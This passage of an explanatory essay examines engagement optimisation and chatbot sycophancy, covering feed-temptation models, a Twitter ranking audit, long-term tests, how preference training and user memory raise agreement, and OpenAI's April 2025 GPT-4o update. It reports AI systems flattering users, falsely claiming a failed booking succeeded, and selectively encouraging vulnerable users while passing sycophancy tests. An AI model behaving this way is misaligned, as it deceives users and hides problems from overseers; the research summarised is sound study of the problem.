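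Their model divides the user into an impulsive part, which reacts to the current item, and a thoughtful part, which plans ahead. The thoughtful part decides whether to visit the feed. During a visit, each item has a probability p of being tempting enough that the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the thoughtful part decides whether to stay. After each item, the user still wants more with probability q. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her but still take up her time.

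Let v be the average value of an item she wants and W the value of what she could have done in the same time. She wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and then sees another p/(1 − p) before she manages to leave. A visit is therefore worth

(v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so she wants ten items. If nothing tempts her, she sees ten and gains 5. If p is 0.5, she sees eleven and gains 4. If the company makes the feed tempting enough to raise p to 0.8, she sees fourteen and gains only 1. A company that measures the length of visits would see each step as an improvement. If p reaches 0.85, she would see almost sixteen items and be worse off than if she had stayed away, so she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and observe that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

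The user in the model leaves because visits are no longer worth her time, not because she has lost trust. She knows how tempting the feed is and has discovered no deception. Her departure still looks very like the collapse that the argument about flattery predicts, so even a sudden departure after months of rising use would be poor evidence of lost trust unless someone had asked the user why she left.

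More engagement isn't always bad in this model. A host who refills a bowl of salad is probably doing the guests a favour, and a company can lengthen visits by offering better posts instead of more tempting ones. The length of visits alone doesn't show which it has done.

Users who know that the software tracks their responses might try to steer it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this as a game in which users settle on a way of responding and the software then chooses whatever keeps them engaged longest. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Say she listens to 20 songs in a row when the software starts her on the singer, and five when it starts her on calm music. To make calm music the better choice for the software, she has to accept the singer less than a quarter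 (5/20) of the time.

Each refusal means giving up something she would have enjoyed. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who plan far enough ahead, and that the others end up with what suits the software. Users don't have to plan nearly as far ahead if they can send a signal that takes a little effort and has no other benefit, such as clicking a button. In practice, few people send such signals. Most platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that no more than a few percent of their users use the controls that affect ranking, apart from choosing whom to follow.

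Shirali extends the model to a therapy chatbot that can keep a conversation going by validating the user's feelings, even if this delays progress. A user who wanted candour would have to turn down enough pleasant conversations to outweigh the extra length of the ones she accepts. She might easily understand this in advance and still not do it.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's ranking chose for real users with what the same people would have seen in chronological order. They also asked the users about their preferences. This addressed a common objection to audits that use automated accounts, noted in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), that an algorithm may simply reflect what its users prefer.

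The researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read the tweets in random order and judged what emotions the author of each was expressing, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see more like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side.

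The tweets that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD) than those in the chronological feed. After reading the ranked tweets, participants felt worse about their opponents (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD).

A tweet that attacks the other party may please the reader, but it doesn't flatter her. The audit's closest result to flattery is the small improvement in how people felt about their own side, which is the weakest of these effects. The audit therefore supports the broader point that optimising for reactions can favour content for reasons other than its value to the reader, but it provides little evidence about whether such optimisation favours sycophancy.

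Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 SD, but liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. At least for political tweets, then, the feed that increased engagement matched participants' stated preferences somewhat less well.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, keeping the ten the person most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because the re-ranking removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want may therefore produce a feed that reflects their views more closely. When the researchers broke ties between equally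 popular tweets in favour of those without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share from the reader's own side.

The re-ranking used only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected for engagement. A platform could search a much bigger pool and might find civil tweets from opponents that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Each comparison captured a single moment, so the study can't show how people's opinion of Twitter would have changed after a year with either feed.

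### When short and long tests disagree

A short test can report a gain from a change that loses use in the long run. Suppose a change to a feed raises each remaining user's monthly use by 3%, but lowers monthly retention, the share of users who stay from one month to the next, from 95% to 94.5%. If retention is constant at r, a user's expected lifetime is 1/(1 − r) months. It therefore falls from

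1/0.05 = 20 months

to

1/0.055 ≈ 18.2 months

Total use per person changes by a factor of 1.03 × 18.2/20, or about 0.94, so it falls by roughly 6%. A two-week test would still show a gain of nearly 3%. If two equal groups started at the same time, one on each version, the group on the new version would have higher monthly use for the first six months and a higher running total until the fourteenth month.

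A large company has enough users to detect a difference of half a percentage point, but after two weeks nobody can tell whether a person who hasn't opened the app for several days has left for good. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a ranking change takes around a month to have even half its eventual effect on a social media platform's number of daily users.

Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop, who run these experiments, agreed that a short-term gain seldom turns into a long-term loss. In 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data led to the same launch decision as two months in 95% of cases, and researchers at Microsoft reported in 2012 that they could not find one statistically significant effect that had reversed. More often, an effect keeps its sign but changes size. At Pinterest, a feature that put badges on the app increased daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5%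 in the long run.

This evidence deserves some weight, but it is biased. Companies usually stop tests that are going badly and reserve long ones for their most important changes, so they have few chances to see a slow reversal. Two months would also be too short to reveal the loss in the retention example.

The workshop identified a few kinds of change for which reversals are more common, including changes to pricing, aggressive charging in games, and changes to the quality or relevance of content. Facebook, for instance, removed several quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. Removing the measures against clickbait and pages full of advertisements had the biggest effects. After a month these users were more active by most metrics, seeing about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users.

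Accounts of a comparable test at YouTube differ. Sigerson and colleagues say that demoting tabloid-style videos reduced watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but that after three months it was higher than the comparison group's. YouTube's own history doesn't mention the early fall, and gives 0.5% as the gain over two and a half months.

A sycophantic answer is a lower-quality answer, so making a chatbot more sycophantic resembles these exceptions more than a typical test does. The comparison with clickbait is imperfect, though. Someone who clicks on misleading headlines is disappointed within seconds, many times a month, while the café owner was happy with her chatbot's praise until somebody else happened to test it.

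### Fatigue, habit or lost trust

Google's research on advertisements comes closest to explaining why behaviour changes over time. People who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them, which the company calls ads blindness, while those who see good ones may start paying more attention. This learning is hard to measure. A group that sees more advertisements will click more of them simply because there are more to click, and this direct effect varies with the season and other changes to the site.

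Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways of isolating what users have learned. In the simpler method, one group sees the usual advertisements for about three months while another sees, say, a larger number. Then both groups see the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they learned, since the groups now differ only in what they saw before.

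The drawback is that results arrive only at the end. So Google also showed the larger number of advertisements to a new random group each day, drawn from people who almost always saw the usual number. Each day, this group and the long-term group saw the same number, but only the long-term group had had time to learn from it. Comparing the two let the researchers track learning as it happened. Across ten changes to the system, clicking moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

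*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that users became blind to advertisements or more likely to click on them depending on how relevant earlier advertisements had been and how good the pages behind them were. Simple fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since it would not make people click more after seeing good advertisements. Habit probably plays a part, because someone who has stopped looking at advertisements won't notice when they improve. But users also seem to have formed an expectation about whether clicking was worthwhile, which is close to performance trust. Google acted on the results by cutting the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reported that this was good for both users and the business.

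These users lost confidence in the advertisements, not necessarily in Google, and people can stop paying attention to a feature without leaving the product. In a Facebook experiment with 1,810 users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) found that hiding 82% of advertisements increased time on the platform by only 6%. Very intrusive advertisements may do more harm. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* reports that people who saw them on Yahoo's front page visited, searched and clicked up to 6% less, and that the reduction continued over sixty days.

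Facebook's long test of notifications is harder to interpret. As Sigerson and colleagues recount, the company sent some users only the notifications it considered relevant. These users spent less time on Facebook at first, presumably because they had fewer reminders to open it, but after a year they were spending more time than the comparison group. They may have learned that a notification was now worth opening, much as Google's users learned about advertisements, or they may just have been less annoyed and so less inclined to turn notifications off. Time spent doesn't show whether their trust had recovered. Meta similarly stopped sending many Instagram notifications that made little difference to whether people visited, and saw no decline in engagement (Meta, 2022).

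The experiment that comes closest to showing a loss of trust involved Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Researchers made its results less relevant for some users, who then had to refine their searches more often to finish the same task. Sigerson and colleagues quote the conclusion that these users "gradually lost confidence so they came back less frequently". That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it was users' behaviour, and they might equally have returned less often because searching had become hard work. If they did lose trust, it was performance trust, since poor results give users no reason to think a search engine is dishonest.

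A YouTube experiment bears more directly on mirroring. Making the recommendations on the home page more diverse increased the number of people who watched something each day, and the effect grew over more than four months. This suggests that a feed can lose daily viewers by matching their known tastes too closely, although boredom would explain the result as well as distrust would.

Companies sometimes ask users what they think of the company, and ranking seems to make little difference to the answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that attitudes towards the company, like wellbeing and other broad measures, typically move by less than 0.05 SD (a quarter of a conventionally small effect) after one to six months. Facebook's switch to conversations increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. Even large changes to Facebook's products generally had no statistically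 significant effect on whether users thought it "Cares about You", a question that comes fairly close to measuring moral trust.

More recent tests have done little to fill this gap. In its 2026 test of survey-based ranking, Meta reported how well videos matched people's interests and how much people used the product, but not whether they trusted it. The older null results are some evidence against a large loss of trust in feeds within six months. They are weaker evidence against a slow loss, because such measures are, according to an internal Facebook document, "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

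## How training on approval, and memory of the user, produce agreement

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can learn to agree with its users. Its developer trains it partly on people's judgements of its answers, and those people may like agreement. This is the usual explanation of sycophancy, and the mathematics behind it is sound. But experiments published in 2026 show that chatbots also become more agreeable for reasons that have little to do with approval, including the information about the user in their memory.

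### From paired answers to a trained chatbot

A language model starts by learning to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers call the result a base model. It can continue a piece of writing but makes a poor assistant, so they train it further on examples of good answers and then on preferences. For preference training, people choose between pairs of answers, and the reward model learns from their choices to give each answer a score, r. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that one answer beats the other:

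r(A) − r(B) = ln(probability that A wins / probability that B wins)

The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score highly. This can go too far, because the reward model only approximates what people like and gives some bad answers high scores. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, and training tries to maximise

average reward − penalty weight × distance from the original model

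The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This problem has an exact solution, in which the ideal chatbot's probability of giving each answer is the original model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/penalty weight), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this solution to work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

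### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the original model agrees with it half the time. When two answers are otherwise equal, raters choose the one that agrees in 55% of cases. The reward gap between agreeing and correcting is then

ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20

With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that agreed half the time before training therefore agrees about 88% of the time afterwards. The raters' preference was so slight that they might not have noticed it.

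The result depends heavily on the penalty weight and on how often the original model agreed:

| Penalty weight | Model that agreed 50% of the time | Model that agreed 10% of the time | Model that agreed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

A model that rarely accepts a particular falsehood is fairly safe unless the penalty is very weak. The danger is greatest when the model was undecided, which is also when a user would most need an independent opinion.

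The example assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, that the 55% applies to every pair of agreeing and correcting answers, that nothing else about the answers affects their scores, and that training reaches the ideal solution. None of these assumptions is quite true in practice. For example, raters see a limited number of pairs, and developers often stop training early.

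The result is less obvious without the second assumption. Suppose one in ten agreeing answers is blatant flattery, which wins only 5% of the time against a correction, while the other nine are subtle and still win 55% of the time. On average, agreeing answers then score about 0.11 lower than corrections. But with a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that agreed half the time before training ends up agreeing 87% of the time, almost always in the subtle way. Raters who punish obvious flattery may therefore train a chatbot to flatter in ways that are harder to notice.

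Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They used factual questions where the user had either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher, and more truthful on the rest. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the question.

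### Agreement before and after preference training

According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinions. Training on human feedback neither added to this tendency nor removed it.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots gave an argument more favourable feedback if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To find out whether raters could be responsible, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 labelled the answers for 23 features,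 such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature mattered to raters. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. However, truthfulness also helped, and no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also compared answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. But it usually scored a correction higher if it also explained why the user was wrong, though the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The sycophantic answers therefore probably beat bare corrections largely because they included explanations, rather than because they flattered the user. Optimising answers with this reward model increased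 some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when training with the reward model began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

Yao and colleagues traced those stages in 13 versions of open models from five families, and found that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. Base models already shifted towards B when a user included "I think the answer is B" with the question, and they shifted more when the opinion came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. By contrast, the three base models they could test in conversation mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason. Every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model. When the user's objection named a different answer, the trained models switched to it in 61 to 100% of cases.

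The models' willingness to back down appeared after training on example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then increased it in one model family and reduced it in another. The main tests used fairly small models and multiple-choice questions, so larger chatbots might behave differently in open conversation.

Preference training can spread sycophancy even when no person has expressed a preference. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, a model with published training data. They asked it 1,000 questions that it could answer correctly and then challenged each answer. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

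For nearly half of the preference data, the developers assumed that a large model writes better answers than a tiny one, so they had the large model write every preferred answer and the tiny one every rejected answer. The large model happened to back down under challenge 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. Blank and colleagues found no example in the data of a model wrongly backing down, but the trained model still learned to do so. Training on this part of the data alone produced a rate of wrongly backing down of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the researchers swapped the labels so that the tiny model's answers counted as preferred. A chatbot's sycophancy is therefore not good evidence that its users or raters rewarded flattery.

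### Training on users' own ratings

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, but a thumbs-up comes from the person who asked, who may hold the belief that the answer should correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on users' ratings produces more sycophancy, because people favour answers that match their own opinions. OpenAI blamed short-term feedback for the sycophancy of its 2025 GPT-4o update, which fits this conjecture but doesn't prove it.

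In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took training on approval to an extreme by repeatedly training a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the problem, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft, and the chatbot learned to encourage the users who gave good ratings for encouragement.

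The researchers then made only 2% of users in the second setting susceptible to this, describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise and encourage these users while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests did not change.

The users were artificial, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. It does show that a company could measure average sycophancy across all users and find nothing wrong, even though its chatbot was flattering a minority of them. Those users would probably be the least likely to check what the chatbot told them.

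### Whether raters really prefer flattery

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta published *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a more direct test of what raters reward. They argue that earlier work often counted justified agreement as sycophancy.

A language model graded each exchange in two steps to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. It first assessed every claim the user made, using labels such as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or unverifiable. It then rated the chatbot's response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Agreement was unwarranted if the claim needed a correction or qualification that the response didn't give. This could include accepting a false claim without comment, for example by drafting a letter that relied on it. The grader matched the majority view of three human judges on 92% of 299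 examples.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied this method to three public datasets in which people had compared answers. For each dataset, they calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus how often it was less agreeable. They did the same for unwarranted agreement alone. The last column below is a further calculation from their figures. It gives the share of pairs in which people chose the answer with unwarranted agreement, counting only pairs in which exactly one answer contained it.

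| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Gap for all agreement | Gap for unwarranted agreement | Unwarranted agreement won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6% | +2.3% | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6% | +2.0% | 55% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +0.1% | 50% |

These results are evidence against the idea that raters teach models to flatter because they generally prefer flattery. Most of the preference for agreement disappears when justified agreement is excluded. The preference was also often strongest when the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14% in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge users without good reason, so some of the apparent preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of pointless objections.

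The datasets differ most where the user was wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment. People on a public website may choose the answer they enjoy, while annotators in a study of diverse values may think harder about which answer is good. But the three groups also saw different questions and answers, so the contrast may not be due to the people.

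A weaker version of the explanation based on raters still holds. The gaps for unwarranted agreement are small mainly because, in at least 80% of pairs, both answers contained it or neither did. When only one answer contained it, that answer won 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, the same figure as in the worked example that ended at 88%. The comparison is loose because the answers in these pairs also differed in other ways, and the agreeing answer may have won because it was clearer or more detailed. Still, a preference of this size could have a large effect after strong optimisation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model trained mostly on justified agreement might learn that agreement is good in general, but they didn't test this by training a model on the three datasets.

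### Written criteria and warm answers

Many developers now replace some human raters with a language model that judges answers against written criteria, called a rubric. The second part of the Meta study tested whether these rubrics can reward sycophancy by accident. From a list of 3,602 values and value categories, the researchers chose 20 that seemed likely to cause the problem, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They asked another model to write a rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that favoured its opposite.

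They then trained a small Llama model separately with each rubric. On average, models trained on rubrics emphasising the values gave unwarranted agreement in 39.88% of test responses, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the opposite rubrics, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. Emphasising the value led to more unwarranted agreement for all 20 values. The average difference grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 1.66 after 500, and was still growing when training stopped after 1,000.

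The effect is modest, given that the researchers looked for the values most likely to produce it. Emphasising these values added only about two points compared with a neutral rubric, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a developer can reward flattery without asking users for approval, but it doesn't measure how often developers do this.

Training for warmth raises a similar problem. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) reported in *Nature* that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. An earlier version of their paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes instructions for rewriting answers to show empathy, validate the user's feelings and sound like a trusted friend, while preserving every factual detail.

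The finding matters for the distinction between praise and stance adaptation because a company that means to change only its chatbot's manner can also change its answers. This probably happens because, in the text models learn from, people who are being kind also avoid contradicting each other. A user who chose a friendlier chatbot would have no particular reason to expect it to be wrong more often.

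### What the chatbot remembers

Chatbots increasingly keep notes about their users, such as their jobs, opinions and plans, and use them when answering. This can increase agreement without further training. In the last part of the Meta study, 14 models answered 3,298 messages, which a language model had written in the voices of 953 invented people. Each message contained a doubtful claim and some pressure to accept it. The researchers compared the models' answers with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person placed directly before the message.

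The matching profile raised unwarranted agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. All 14 models became more agreeable, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so longer input alone doesn't explain the effect. When such a conversation came between the profile and the message, agreement was only 2.42 points higher than with no added text.

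Personal conversations raised agreement by about two points even when they came from a different invented person. The models therefore seem to respond to the social character of a conversation as well as to facts about the user. They also agreed more with people who signalled they didn't want to be contradicted. With no profile, the rate of unwarranted agreement was 34.2% for these users and 14.0% for those who invited criticism.

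The invented people expressed their preferences more clearly than most real users would, and the messages were designed around their personalities. Jain and colleagues collected real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI system. They sent an average of 90 messages each, over 10 different days. The researchers then gave five models either a student's whole conversation or a memory profile that summarised it, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that this person was at fault.

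The rates with no added text, and the changes with each kind, were as follows:

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no added text | Change with the whole conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
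| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a profile summarising the conversation had a much larger effect than the conversation itself, although it contained less information. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise the answer, which came with the profiles, may have mattered more than the facts about the user. Some models also became more agreeable when given conversations that had nothing to do with the students, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

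The students also read explanations of political topics, some of which a model had written with access to their conversations. Access alone didn't bring the explanations closer to the students' views. But when a model had accurately guessed a student's politics from the conversation, its explanations were closer by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A model has to know someone's politics to reflect them, but it can agree that the person behaved well without knowing anything about them.

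The size of the memory effect is very uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both studies tested, became 45 points more sycophantic in one and only about 2 points in the other. The studies used different questions, instructions and definitions of sycophancy, and Gemini's rate of sycophancy without a profile was already close to half in the Meta study. Neither study tested a commercial product's memory, since companies don't reveal exactly how theirs works. Two weeks is also short compared with the months or years over which a real profile might build up.

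Memory could also make flattery harder for users to notice. If the café owner's chatbot has recorded that she has wanted to run a café since childhood, it may respond more gently to her plan than to a stranger's. She might discover this if a friend submitted the same plan from another account and got a franker answer. Without that comparison, a flattering answer may seem especially well considered because it refers to her own circumstances.

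### Changing the data, the reward or the memory

Developers could start by improving the ratings. If Shapira and colleagues are right about people who rate answers to their own questions, it would help to have someone else rate those answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using wider groups of raters and checking that a dataset contains enough cases in which the best answer disagrees with the user. Explaining corrections would also help, since Sharma and colleagues' reward model usually preferred a correction to flattery once the correction included reasons.

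Removing bad examples from the training data has had limited success. Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 of OLMo 3's training pairs with little effect on sycophancy, because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset. Which models had written the answers mattered more. Training on answers from a varied pool of models, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better ones, produced less than half the increase. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations in which the chatbot lied about bookings, it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

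Another option is to leave the ratings alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the worked example, subtracting 0.20 cancels the raters' preference exactly. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. But the model would still agree half the time, because the penalty only prevents an increase. The method also requires software that can reliably recognise agreement, including agreement by omission. A chatbot trained against an imperfect detector may learn the forms of agreement that the detector misses, much as it can learn the subtle flattery that raters miss.

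Rubrics are easier to inspect than thousands of ratings. A developer can read them for phrases that reward deference, or test them on pairs of flattering and candid answers before training.

To limit the effect of memory, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the user's profile from the chatbot when a question calls for factual correction. Jain and colleagues propose showing users which remembered details shaped an answer and letting them reduce personalisation. They also suggest that a chatbot could compare its answer with one written without memory of the user, which is roughly how they measured sycophancy. Neither study tested whether these proposals work or how users would react to them.

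Yao and colleagues found that later training made models much more confident in their answers, so a user's opinion changed those answers less often even when it carried as much weight as before. Developers should therefore be careful about counting fewer changed answers as success. The same confidence also makes models less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user is right. A good model would keep a well-founded answer when the user merely objects, give more weight to a credible source than to an unreliable one, and change its mind more readily when it was unsure. None of the models in the study did all three, but each behaviour was possible for at least one of them.

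## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what users did next

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published two accounts of how it had trained and tested the update, and employees later told journalists more. These accounts describe in detail how short-term feedback led OpenAI to release a flattering chatbot. How the update affected users' trust is much less clear, and it was public too briefly to reveal any long-term effect.

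### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and OpenAI revised it repeatedly without changing its name. Users' approval had shaped it well before April 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal report, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method scored little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers still kept using it because GPT-4o was popular, although some staff had warned against overusing it.

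The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and gave it more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

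An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer a score of 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, the candid answer wins. If the thumbs signal has 40% of the weight, the scores become

candid: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

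and training now favours flattery. The order changes when the thumbs signal reaches about 36% of the weight, so a fairly small adjustment near that point could change the chatbot's behaviour a lot. OpenAI has not said how much weight the real signals had.

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests before its release, but none of the tests used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet made this work part of the release process. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later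 described that decision as "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose which version to release. The company narrowed many candidates down to a handful and tested those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language, but OpenAI released it anyway. The article doesn't include figures for how strongly users preferred HH or how many more of them returned.

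The evidence that OpenAI tuned this product to users' short-term reactions is about as good as outsiders could hope for. Users' ratings influenced the training, and their reactions then helped decide which version the company released. The evidence that users were rewarding flattery is weaker, because HH was also meant to be better at science and coding, and people may have come back for that. OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They were well placed to judge, but the company hasn't published the analysis.

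### Five days in public

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday afternoon Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a post quoted by Fortune that free users were back on the old version and that paying users should follow later that day.

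Users had complained right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Like the café owner's friend, this user had tried a plainly bad idea on the chatbot.

People in the A/B test liked a version that others ridiculed a few days later. This may be because the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, while a quieter majority went on liking it. It may also be because people in the test saw only their own conversations, whereas after the release users could compare the extravagant praise they were all getting. Both explanations could be true, and no published data distinguish them.

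OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. It described GG's behaviour as "more balanced", but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The default model was therefore still sycophantic, though less obviously so. The April complaints show that some people notice blatant flattery within hours or days. They are poor evidence that people eventually notice milder flattery, which provoked no comparable backlash.

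For some users, the danger was continuing to trust the chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases can't be used to estimate how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without the flattery. But the article describes people who talked for many hours every day to a chatbot that confirmed false and sometimes dangerous beliefs, and these users would have benefited from losing trust in it earlier.

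### The protest when GPT-4o disappeared

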